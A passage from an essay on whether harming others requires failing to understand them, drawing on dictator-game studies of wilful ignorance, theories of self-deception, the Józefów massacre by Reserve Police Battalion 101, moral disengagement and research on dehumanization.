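| Other offenders | 22% | 39% |

The researchers suggested that all the patients had learned to read other people's feelings, and that those with psychopathy had used the skill to exploit them. If this is right, the program comes close to testing whether understanding others leads to caring about them, and the answer depends on the person. But nobody assigned the men to the program at random, and its methods, which included nude encounter sessions and LSD, could have made the men with psychopathy worse in other ways.

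Later results are less bleak. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) found that young offenders with psychopathic features committed fewer serious crimes after intensive treatment than similar offenders did after ordinary juvenile custody. The treated offenders may have come to care about other people, or may only have learned that violence didn't benefit them. Meffert's team hoped therapy could make empathy more automatic, but said nobody yet knew how.

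Researchers know much less about whether everyday sadism lasts, because most experiments measure it only once. Even a trait that lasts for decades may not be reflectively stable. A man may be cruel at 20 and at 50 because he has never seriously asked himself whether he wants to be. If he becomes less cruel with age, that may not be because he has learned anything about his victims.

### Failing at their own aims

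People with psychopathy often do badly by their own standards. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's classic 1941 account of the condition describes charming, intelligent patients who threw away jobs and marriages for no reason they could give. One might conclude that a callous life is incoherent, and that not caring about others eventually damages one's own projects.

Part of the pattern comes from how psychologists define psychopathy. The PCL-R gives points for impulsivity, for having no realistic long-term goals and for a varied criminal record. A callous man who plans carefully and never gets caught gets none of these points, so he may not count as a psychopath.

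Callousness and impulsiveness may also have different effects. Camp, Skeem and colleagues studied them separately in 158 male offenders, partly because courts that use the PCL-R may assume it identifies cold predators. In *Psychopathy Traits and Violent Assault Among Men*, Reidy, Lilienfeld and colleagues write that the antisocial part of psychopathy generally predicts future violence best. But they warn that this may be circular, because the antisocial score already reflects past violence, and that most of the evidence comes from offenders. In their study of 600 men, many of whom had never been arrested, callousness was also associated with violence.

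Studying prisoners can make callous people look more impulsive than they are. Suppose half of 1,000 callous men are impulsive and half are careful, and 40 percent of the impulsive men but only 5 percent of the careful ones end up in prison. A researcher who studies the prisoners will find 200 impulsive men and 25 careful ones, and may conclude that callousness and impulsiveness go together, although in this example they are unrelated.

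Some of the failures could still come from how people with psychopathy deal with others. If a swindler doesn't automatically notice what people are thinking, he may miss the moment his partner starts to suspect him. That gives him a good reason to pay more attention to her, but no reason to care about her unless caring would help him pay attention.

Impulsiveness doesn't make a harmful preference incoherent. A generous man who gives his rent money to a stranger on a whim, and then can't help anyone for a month, also defeats his own aims. He should plan better, but his mistake doesn't show that generosity is incoherent.

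## Choosing not to know in the dictator game

People who are neither sadistic nor psychopathic also harm others for their own benefit, and many of them would rather not know they are doing it. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one player, the "dictator", alone decides how much money he and a stranger will get. Dana, Weber and Kuang designed a version that lets dictators avoid learning whether they are hurting the stranger (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 2007).

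### An extra dollar

Each dictator chose between $6 and $5 for himself. In the basic version, he knew that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1, while taking $5 would give the stranger $5 too. About 74 percent gave up the extra dollar.

Other dictators knew only that one of two equally likely payoff tables applied. In one, their interests conflicted with the stranger's, as in the basic version. In the other, the $6 option was better for both.

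| Dictator's choice | Stranger gets, if interests conflict | Stranger gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1 | $5 |
| $5 | $5 | $1 |

A dictator could click a free button to see which table applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 percent never clicked, and that 86 percent of those took the $6. The few who took $5 without looking are puzzling. Either choice gives the stranger $3 on average, so they gave up a dollar with no reason to expect that it would help.

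Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who are fair in the basic version mainly dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or others, and don't care much about the stranger's payoff.

Dictators may have had more innocent reasons for not clicking the button. Clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, and people often feel less responsible for harm that results from doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original experiment, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that didn't. Every dictator had to open one of them. They also arranged the payments in envelopes so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what.

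| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Took $6 when the harm was known from the start | 26% | 22% |
| Chose not to look | 44% | 53% |
| Took $6 when interests conflicted but the table was hidden at first | 63% | 78% |
| Took $6 after looking and finding a conflict | 25% | 60% |

Both experiments were small. Larson and Capra had only 54 students, half of whom were recipients who made no decisions, so the 60 percent represents a small number of people. But participants avoided the information just as often when avoiding it took as much effort as looking.

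About a quarter of the original dictators took the $6 even though they knew exactly what it would do to the stranger. So some people still preferred the extra dollar with accurate knowledge of the harm, at least when the harm was a loss of $4.

### How common avoidance is

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of these experiments, combined 56 treatment effects, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided it. Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

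Avoidance rates vary widely around the average. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found rates from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies that used the original game, with a median of 44. In one experiment by Grossman, avoidance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the payoffs unless they opted out. Time pressure increases avoidance. Experiments in Norway did not find the usual effect, and *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, which did not limit its sample to students, also suggests that the effect depends heavily on context.

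Some participants may not be avoiding information deliberately. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory could explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these games. A few people avoid information in order to be generous, refusing to find out how much kindness would cost them in case they are tempted to change their minds.

People outside rich Western countries also avoid knowing how their choices affect others. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, tested people in countries as different as Kenya, Japan and Argentina. Molho's summary, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, gives the number of participants as 7,978. Across the whole sample, people made fewer generous choices when they could stay ignorant. Information made the most difference to people prone to guilt. Telling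 participants that everyone would see their choices online made almost no difference, though the audience were strangers who couldn't reward or punish them later.

### What looking is worth

Free information can't make things worse on average for an agent who acts alone and has fixed preferences about outcomes. The agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, and it gains whenever the information leads it to a better choice.

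Information can hurt someone whom others are trying to influence. For example, a shop assistant who knows the combination of the safe may be in more danger from robbers than one who doesn't. Dictators in the game don't have this problem, because the stranger can't do anything to them.

Suppose a dictator's utility is his own payoff plus *w* times the stranger's, as with the landlord and his tenant. If he doesn't look, taking $6 is always better than taking $5, because the stranger's expected payoff is $3 either way. His expected utility is then 6 + 3*w*. If he looks, he can pick the better option in whichever table applies.

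| Weight on the stranger | Utility without looking | Best choice if interests conflict | Best choice if interests agree | Average utility with looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 (kind) | 7.5 | $5, worth 7.5 | $6, worth 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| *w* = 0 (indifferent) | 6 | $6, worth 6 | $6, worth 6 | 6 | 0 |
| *w* = −0.5 (spiteful) | 4.5 | $6, worth 5.5 | $5, worth 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

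The spiteful dictator values the information exactly as much as the kind one. He will happily take $6 if that hurts the stranger, but if the $6 choice is also better for the stranger, he would rather give up a dollar to make the stranger lose four. Without looking, he can't tell which choice does more harm. For the same reason, a consistent sadist would want to know what causes suffering.

The indifferent dictator has no reason to look or to avoid looking. The same is true of anyone whose weight is between −0.25 and 0.25, because he will take the $6 whatever he finds out.

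These weights make the high rate of avoidance hard to explain. By this formula, the 74 percent who gave up a dollar in the basic version must have had weights of at least 0.25. Except for anyone exactly at 0.25, they should all want to look. If the dictators in the hidden version were similar people, at most about 26 percent had no reason to look, yet 44 percent didn't look. The gap is wider in Larson and Capra's replication, where only 22 percent took the $6 in the basic version but 53 percent avoided looking in the hidden one. Spiekermann concludes that the results can't be explained by theories in which dictators care only about how much money each person gets.

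Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which participants remained ignorant even though it cost them money. Laziness or inattention might explain some cases of ignorance, but not these. If these participants understood the choice, something other than the two payoffs must have mattered to them.

The people who chose not to look might have wanted to avoid feeling guilty. Suppose a woman puts no weight on the stranger's payoff, but would feel guilty if she knowingly took $4 from him to gain $1, and would give up $3 to avoid that guilt. If she looks and finds that their interests conflict, she will take $5 instead of $6. Looking costs her $1 half the time, so she should be willing to pay up to 50 cents not to look.

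Or they might expect the information to change what they want. Suppose an indifferent man thinks that seeing the stranger's payoffs will make him care, raising the weight he puts on them from 0 to 0.5. He would then take the $5 if their interests conflicted. That is a loss by his current preferences, so he too should pay up to 50 cents to stay ignorant. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, he is protecting his current values, though his are selfish.

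Neither person is formally incoherent. The woman's preferences include her own feelings as well as the money, and the man foresees a change that he doesn't want. A third person might simply be torn between wanting the dollar and wanting to be fair, and might avoid looking at the other player's payoff so that the desire to be fair doesn't affect the choice. All three would take the $6 only if they hadn't seen that payoff.

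This finding gives some support to the view that harming others requires ignorance, but mostly where the harm is a side effect of getting something else. A man who takes the extra dollar would be just as pleased if the stranger did well too. Someone who wanted the stranger to suffer, as Caligula might, would click the button at once to learn the stranger's payoff.

### What people are avoiding

Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people avoid thinking about suffering because sympathy hurts. He thinks a child would soon unlearn borrowed dread, but that sympathy continues to hurt because it comes from an innate reaction.

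Thoughts can trigger it as well as sights. If you see a large spider in your bedroom, you don't feel safe once you close your eyes, because you still believe the spider is there. In the same way, turning away from a suffering friend isn't enough to end the discomfort. You have to help her, stop thinking about her, or come to see her situation differently. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail:

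- You don't pay attention to the person.
- You pay attention without really seeing a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity or thinking of her as a machine.
- You see her as an enemy, which makes her suffering feel good.
- You see her as unimportant, which weakens the reaction.
- You think she is doing well when she isn't.

Any of these can happen by accident, but people also have a motive to bring them about, because sympathy is unpleasant. The mine owner, for example, stays away from his mine and persuades himself that the miners are content.

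Seeing the sufferer as an enemy is the most worrying way to escape sympathy, because it can turn indifference into malice. A man upset by his victims' cries might come to hate the victims because hatred is more comfortable than pity, and then enjoy their cries. If so, some malevolent preferences begin as a way of coping with sympathy. Government propaganda can make this easier by teaching people to hate the victims.

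There is independent evidence that people and animals sometimes deal with distress by escaping it. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) describes rats that freed their trapped cage mates, but were less inclined to do so once an anxiety-reducing drug had relieved their own distress. People who become very upset by someone's suffering may also withdraw instead of helping. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, Zaki cites experiments in which people avoided situations likely to arouse empathy when it would cost them money or cause them pain.

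Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety can also force us to pay attention to something we would rather ignore, and love gives us other reasons to stay with a friend.

Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele (2017) instead explain avoidance as a way to protect one's self-image. In their model, people aren't sure how much they care about others, and they judge themselves partly by what they do. Taking the $6 without looking is weaker evidence that they don't care than taking it after finding out that it hurts the stranger.

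Suppose that out of 100 dictators, 50 are selfish and the other 50 would give up a dollar if they knew it would help. Anyone who discovers a conflict and still takes the $6 has shown that he is selfish. But suppose none of the selfish people look, and 20 of the generous ones don't either, because they are in a hurry. Someone who hasn't looked then has a 20 in 70 chance of being generous, or about 29 percent. Because some generous people also miss the information by accident, a person who avoids it deliberately can still hope that he is a decent person who was in a hurry.

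Both explanations fit the original experiment. In Byrnes's account, the dictator avoids the thought of the stranger's loss, while in the self-image account he avoids evidence that he is selfish. We could distinguish them by telling a dictator that a computer has already made the choice and asking if he wants to know what the stranger got. Sympathy would still give him a reason to avoid bad news, but protecting his self-image wouldn't, because the news couldn't show that he was selfish.

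The evidence from these games favors self-image. Grossman and Hua report that people are much more willing to look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, and that cues meant to arouse empathy didn't reduce avoidance. But nobody suffers much from getting $1 instead of $5 in an experiment, and sympathy could matter a great deal more to someone who runs a mine or a slaughterhouse.

Concern for one's image can also either encourage or discourage looking at suffering. Byrnes thinks it makes us look, because we admire people who do, whereas Grossman and van der Weele think it can make us look away. The effect presumably depends on whether looking away seems innocent. Vu suggests that a heavily moralistic appeal may backfire by making people feel threatened, but she says researchers still need to test this properly.

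Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, explain the choice by how people understand their obligations, without appealing to sympathy or self-flattery. Some people think the right action depends on the facts, so they want as many facts as possible. Others think it depends on what they believe, so they seek only information likely to reduce what they owe. Someone in the second group might sincerely believe that he must return a lost wallet if he knows whose it is, but needn't open it to find out. His rule is convenient and may be a bad one, but he follows it consistently.

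These motives can coexist. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tests the self-image explanation against alternatives and finds support for more than one motive.

### How people keep from knowing

A dictator who doesn't click the button doesn't have to deceive himself. He can correctly believe there is a 50 percent chance that he is hurting the stranger, and leave without finding out. This is harder for the mine owner because he keeps receiving complaints, and if he can't avoid the evidence, he has to explain it away.

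People can persuade themselves of convenient things quickly. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenters credited one of them, the dictator, with more money per envelope, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. When dictators divided the total, they kept 59 percent on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two other people in the same positions. They still tended to favor the one with the higher credit, even though they had nothing to gain. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally.

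The dictators seem to have adopted a principle that justified what they had already done, though the experiment can't entirely rule out that they instead identified with the person in their old position. In either case, they kept favoring that position after they no longer had a selfish reason to.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that natural selection favors self-deception because it helps us deceive others, and he and William von Hippel developed the idea in 2011. A liar may give himself away because he is nervous or because he struggles to keep two versions of events apart. If he believes his own story, he avoids both problems, and people may punish him less when they discover it was false. For example, the mine owner will reassure an inspector more convincingly if he has first reassured himself.

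An experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) supports this. Participants who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test became more confident about their results, and greater confidence made them more persuasive.

One objection is that most people are poor at detecting lies, so a liar gains little by believing his own. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate people's ability to detect lies, because participants usually judge strangers they can't question, and the liars have little at stake. That seems fair, but false beliefs can also harm the person who holds them. For example, a mine owner who convinces himself that the roof is safe may be standing under it when it falls.

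People can also fool others without fooling themselves. In another experiment that Spiekermann describes, readers of a German newspaper divided either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When they had €3,000 and the stranger wouldn't learn this, 7.6 percent gave exactly €500, which would look like an even split of €1,000. Only 2.6 percent did so when the stranger would learn the real amount. The extra 5 percent presumably knew they were giving less than half.

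Avoidance also doesn't seem to depend on being observed. Larson and Capra's dictators avoided looking even though nobody could identify them, and publicity barely affected the people in Molho's experiment. Trivers could answer that a habit that evolved to impress others may continue in private, just as we still enjoy sugar when we have plenty to eat. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

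The philosopher Alfred Mele is more interested in how self-deception works than in what it is for. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argues that most self-deception is unintentional. Wanting something to be true affects which evidence we notice, how we interpret it and when we stop looking, and these biases can leave us with a false belief. On the traditional view, by contrast, I deceive myself much as I deceive someone else, so I must know the truth and intend to make myself believe the opposite. It is hard to see how I could succeed, since I would know about the trick.

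Mele also thinks we demand more evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would hurt us. The owner will spend a fortune on repairs if he wrongly concludes that the mine is dangerous, but the miners will suffer most of the harm if he wrongly concludes that it is safe. He may therefore accept one reassuring letter from a foreman as proof that all is well and dismiss ten complaints as inconclusive, without ever having to lie to himself.

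Some critics reply that this makes self-deception too much like wishful thinking. Others, including José Luis Bermúdez, point out that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so a desire alone can't explain why people become biased in one case and not another. Also, a man who avoids every road past his mine seems to need to know where the bad news is in order to keep away from it.

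The dictator game suggests how Mele could answer this last criticism. Dictators who don't click only suspect that they might be harming someone, and that is enough to make some of them avoid finding out. The mine owner could also act on a suspicion, without secretly knowing the truth. He would then be handling the evidence badly, but he wouldn't be holding two contradictory beliefs.

If a mine owner deceives himself about complaints, we still don't know whether he would keep the mine running if he read them fairly. If he would close it, his preference for keeping it open isn't reflectively stable. An owner who reads and believes every complaint and still keeps the mine open has no need to deceive himself.

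## Himmler, the killing units and dehumanization

In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told a meeting of SS generals in Posen that he wanted to speak frankly about the extermination of the Jews. He said most of them knew what it meant to see 100 corpses lying side by side, or 500, or 1,000. He praised them for having "stuck it out" and remained decent fellows. Unlike the mine owner who deceives himself and has to explain away his workers' complaints, Himmler reminded his men of the corpses and told them to be proud.

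Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the speech as evidence of a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Himmler followed his principles despite his sympathy. By sympathy Bennett means any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to hurt them. It is a feeling, not a judgment about what one ought to do, so it can conflict with a person's principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck follows his sympathy instead. He believes that helping his friend Jim escape from slavery is wrong and sets out to turn him in, but he can't say the words, and he despises himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

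Himmler thought his men could fail either by becoming "heartless ruffians" or by going soft and having nervous breakdowns. On Bennett's reading, he wanted them to keep their pity and act against it, as he did himself. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician, Felix Kersten, blamed on a divided mind.

But Himmler may not have been talking about pity for the Jews. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, thought Himmler's trick was to turn the killers' pity toward themselves, so that they dwelt on the horrible things they had to watch and not on what they were doing to people. Some of Bennett's evidence fits her reading better than his. For example, Himmler boasted that his men had murdered the Jews without any damage to their own "minds and souls". A man can also be sick at the sight of corpses without wishing that the people were still alive.

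Kersten's testimony gives Bennett more support. Kersten reports that Himmler admitted the Jews would suffer greatly, called this a heavy burden for himself, and said that greatness has to step over dead bodies. Kersten is a doubtful witness, since historians have found that he invented some of his wartime exploits. On either reading, though, Himmler knew that his victims suffered and went on having them killed.

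If Himmler did pity his victims, he was in conflict with himself, but his preferences could still be coherent. Bennett points out that good people have conflicts of the same kind. A mother may hardly be able to bear handing her sick child to the doctor while he clings to her and screams, but she should do it anyway. Himmler's fault lay in the principle he put above his pity.

Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, imagined people who have no such conflict. Edwards thought sinners deserve eternal torment. He wrote that the saints in heaven will understand how terrible the sufferings of the damned are, hear their shrieks, and rejoice. In his account, they will feel no pity because they know God feels none. These saints understand the pain correctly, so any mistake they make is about whether anyone could deserve it.

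### One day at Józefów

Himmler gave orders and seldom saw anyone die, but the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, whom the historian Christopher Browning studied, shot people at point-blank range. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. Many had been dock workers or truck drivers. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs their first massacre from the interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

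At dawn on July 13, 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them in tears that they had to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, nearly all of them women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and then ten or twelve more. In the company that began the shooting, each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was going to kill, made that person lie face down, and fired into the neck.

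Some of the men couldn't continue. One gave up after shooting an old woman. Another fired past his fourth victim, ran into the trees and vomited. A third asked to stop when he discovered that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German from Kassel. But most kept shooting until evening. In *Ordinary Men*, excerpted in 2024, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, never became killers.

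Fear of punishment doesn't explain this. In hundreds of postwar trials, defendants said that severe punishment was inevitable for anyone who refused to kill unarmed civilians, but none could document a case of it. Trapp protected the men who refused, including a lieutenant who had asked for a different assignment the day before the massacre. The lieutenant later explained that he had a prosperous business to return to and didn't need a police career, and that he had known many Jews through his work.

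Browning thinks most of the others conformed. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and seemed to be criticizing them. Most of those who refused therefore said they were too weak to shoot, rather than too good, describing their decency as a failing, as Huck did.

The interrogations took place some twenty years or more after the massacre, and the men had good reasons to hide what they had felt. They hardly mentioned antisemitism, and Browning doesn't claim to know what their silence means. Daniel Goldhagen, who used much of the same testimony, concluded that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. If he is right, their horror at Józefów may have been mostly disgust at the blood.

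After Józefów, the battalion's commanders and the SS often divided the work. The policemen surrounded ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them out of sight. Auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited in prisoner-of-war camps did much of the most brutal work. The policemen later described these deportations with little sense of responsibility, saying "I was only in the police cordon there."

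Shooting also became easier with practice. Many men who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads and for "Jew hunts", in which they searched the forests for people in hiding and shot them. One lieutenant, whom Browning calls Gnade, had once hurried his men away from Minsk to avoid taking part in a killing, but he later learned to enjoy killing. Others never got used to it. A captain had stomach cramps so severe that he had to stay in bed, but he hid his illness to keep his command.

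Distance affects people in laboratories too. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, which Browning discusses, a scientist told participants to give a man what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. About two-thirds continued to the highest shock when they could hear him protest, 40 percent when they could also see him, and 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. Vivid contact with suffering evidently deters people, as Pearce would expect. But most of the men at Józefów kept killing despite very close contact with their victims, and the effect of that contact wore off for many of them.

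A man shooting his fiftieth victim knows at least as much about what he is doing as he did when he shot his first. Pearce could say that the man no longer takes in the pain in front of him. If so, the man has lost a feeling, like the prison guard who no longer vomits, but nobody has told him anything false.

### Excuses

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that most people have moral standards that would make them feel guilty about being cruel, but that they can be cruel without giving up these standards if they find a way to stop the standards from applying. He called this *moral disengagement* and described eight ways people do it. The history of Battalion 101 contains examples of all eight.

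- *Moral justification*: treating the harm as a good deed. Lewis (1997), in *Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the Jozefow Massacre*, reproduces the testimony of a metalworker who shot only children. His neighbor had just shot their mothers, and he reasoned that they couldn't live without them.
- *Euphemism*: a captain told some of his men before Józefów that they had an "extremely interesting task" the next day.
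- *Comparison with something worse*: Trapp told the men to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany.
- *Passing responsibility upward*: Trapp complained bitterly about the massacre but said that orders were orders.
- *Spreading responsibility around*: a man in the cordon could tell himself that he had only stood there.
- *Ignoring the consequences*: the trains to Treblinka took the victims away to die somewhere else.
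- *Blaming the victims*: witnesses recalled Trapp saying that the Jews had helped the partisans, or had started a boycott of Germany.
- *Dehumanization*: a police training pamphlet described Jews as having a "parasitical instinct".

Blaming the victims and dehumanizing them usually involve false beliefs about them, and ignoring the consequences is a way of avoiding information, like declining to look at the other player's payoff in the dictator game. But a policeman who says that the orders came from Berlin may know exactly what the woman in front of him feels. His mistake, if he is making one, is about his own responsibility.

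People who need excuses find cruelty difficult. Caligula wouldn't need excuses, and perhaps Gnade didn't either once he had begun to enjoy the killing. So Bandura's theory explains how people with scruples manage to do terrible things, but it doesn't imply that everyone who does them has scruples to overcome.

### Whether killers see their victims as less than human

According to a popular hypothesis, mass cruelty requires dehumanization, because most people can't bring themselves to slaughter those they see as fully human. Propagandists talk as if they believed this. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* mentions Nazis who compared Jews to rats and lice, and Hutu propagandists who called Tutsis snakes and cockroaches. If the hypothesis is right, the killers badly misunderstood their victims, and genocide is poor evidence that people can be cruel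 to those they understand.

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tested a precise version of this idea. People tend to judge minds on two scales, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act intentionally. Landry and colleagues took 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They measured how often feeling words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" and planning words such as "plan" and "think" appeared in passages about Jews and in other passages from the same material. They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

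| | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling words before July 1941 | Fell | Rose |
| Planning words before July 1941 | No clear trend | Rose |
| Planning words when the killing began | Jumped | Jumped by about the same amount |
| Change in the trend of planning words afterward | Upward, but not quite significant | Downward |

Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists first denied that Jews could feel, which made it easier not to care about them. Once the killing had begun, the propagandists portrayed Jews as cunning demons, perhaps to reassure the killers or because Germany was losing the war. The evidence for this second stage is weaker. Words about planning rose sharply in July 1941 whether or not a passage was about Jews, so the rise can't show much about how propagandists saw Jews in particular.

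Counting words also misses a lot. "Sadistic" and "hatred" both counted as feeling words, and both became more common in passages about Jews after the killing began, though neither would make a reader more sympathetic. The data also had large gaps. Only 58 of the 210 months had at least 100 words about Jews, and most of the missing months came before July 1941.

We also can't assume that the shooters believed what the propagandists wrote. Browning looked at about 200 issues of the weekly circulars for Battalion 101's branch of the police and found relatively little about Jews. The most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, when hardly any Jews were left alive in the battalion's area. He thinks years of propaganda made the men feel superior to Jews and contemptuous of them but didn't prepare them to kill.

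Bloom (2017), in *Beastly – The Root of All Cruelty?*, objects to the hypothesis itself. He describes a television drama in which soldiers hunt "roaches" because implants in their brains make people look and sound like monsters. He thinks real killers often don't need to see their victims this way. Philosophy Talk reports his example of men who attack women because they feel humiliated by them, which the men would not feel if they saw the women as animals. Cognition and Culture's *How human are the dehumanised?* quotes the philosopher Kate Manne, who argues more generally that a being that can reason and judge is also someone "who could coerce, manipulate, humiliate, or shame you".

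Manne and the psychologist Harriet Over are also among those who think killers call people vermin to degrade them, as Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. Degrading someone works only if he can understand the insult. Over adds that killers also call their victims criminals and traitors, which only people can be.

Bloom admits that some violence comes from dehumanization. In the Philosophy Talk discussion, Alison Gopnik suggested bombing as an example. A bomber crew that wants to destroy a factory gains nothing from the suffering of people nearby, and may find the work easier if it doesn't think of them as people. Revenge is different because the person taking it needs the victim to suffer and to know why.

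### Harm for money and harm as punishment

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments that tested this difference. The experiments measured dehumanization by asking how capable the victims were of planning and of feeling pain, love and hate.

In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to approve of using them (a correlation of −0.39). But how much of a mind people saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was almost unrelated to whether they approved of killing them (−0.01). In the second experiment, 101 people judged American drone strikes. When the question was about Iraqi civilians who would die as a side effect, people who saw less of a mind in the civilians approved more (−0.34), but there was no significant relationship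 when the question was about terrorists.

In the third experiment, Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. To change how people saw the victim, they described him to some participants only as "a man" and to others as John, 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also insecure.

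| Reason for breaking his thumb | Willingness if he is "a man" | Willingness if he is John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description made a significant difference only when the motive was money. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the two rows was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" is also very different from calling him a cockroach, because it leaves out his personality without denying that he has one.

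The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money rated him as less human than people who didn't imagine hurting him, but imagining punishing him did not have this effect. When the stranger seemed to have little humanity, some people who imagined hurting him for his immoral behavior rated him as more human. So a wish to punish can also distort how someone sees a victim, by leading them to think he has more of a mind than he does.

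FORRT's replication database entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists one successful replication, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) supports the claim about instrumental violence, or violence for gain. People who came to see animals as more able to feel were less willing to hurt them for human benefit, although some of the overall effects were uncertain.

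*The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, however, found in three studies that the angrier and more disgusted people were with an offender, the more they dehumanized him, with correlations of about 0.3. So people do sometimes see those they want to punish as less than human.

In the largest test so far of whether dehumanization differs from dislike, Landry and colleagues (2025) combined 120 studies with a total of 128,022 participants. Many of these studies showed participants a picture of human evolution, from a creature on all fours to an upright person, and asked how "evolved" a group was. Support for violence correlated 0.35 with dehumanization and only 0.16 with dislike. In an analysis that included both, only dehumanization still predicted support for violence.

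Most of the studies measured dislike crudely, by asking how warm or cold people felt toward a group, which may have understated its importance. Landry and colleagues therefore measured stronger emotions, such as hatred and disgust, in new surveys in four settings, including Russia and Ukraine during their war. Dehumanization again predicted support for violence. An experiment with 753 Americans suggested that dehumanization can also increase this support, though people who support violence may not commit it.

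These results don't refute Rai and colleagues, because the two teams mean different things by dehumanization. Someone who places terrorists near the bottom of the evolution picture may think they are depraved while knowing that they feel pain. Landry and colleagues say that devout Nazis recognized Jews as biologically human but thought they lacked the moral qualities of true human beings. That belief is false and vicious, but a person can hold it and still know that the victim is suffering. So the hypothesis that killers see their victims as less than human could be largely true without showing that killers fail to understand what their victims feel.

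### Hatred that rests on a mistake

Even so, people who dehumanize others often misunderstand them in other ways. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Dehumanisation errors* that we tend to see outside groups as more uniform, coherent and organized than they are. He also says torturers are worse than ordinary interrogators at getting true information. He means insight into others, not sympathy with them, and adds that this is not "a universal law by any means".

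The Nazi idea of a Jewish conspiracy is an extreme case of the error Armstrong describes. The police pamphlets Browning read blamed Jews for Christianity, liberalism and communism, three movements that have fought one another for much of their history. Anyone who had known a few Jews, as the lieutenant had, had more reason to doubt that they were all working on one plan.

Correcting errors of this kind doesn't always help the victims. A torturer who learns that pain produces false confessions may switch to gentler methods, or he may stop asking questions and keep torturing for amusement. What he does depends on whether he tortured only because he thought it would get him the truth or also wanted his victim to suffer.

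Suppose a mayor in wartime is deciding whether to drive 100 refugees out of his town. If he does, they will lose 1,000 in total. He believes there is an 80 percent chance that they are spies, in which case the town would lose 2,000 by letting them stay. The expected benefit of driving them out is 1,600. Later he learns that the chance is 1 percent, so the expected benefit is only 20. As with the landlord, *w* is the weight he gives to the refugees' welfare.

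| Weight on the refugees | Value of driving them out when he fears spies | Value after he learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 (sympathetic) | 1,600 − 500 = 1,100 | 20 − 500 = −480 |
| *w* = 0 (indifferent) | 1,600 | 20 |
| *w* = −0.5 (spiteful) | 1,600 + 500 = 2,100 | 20 + 500 = 520 |

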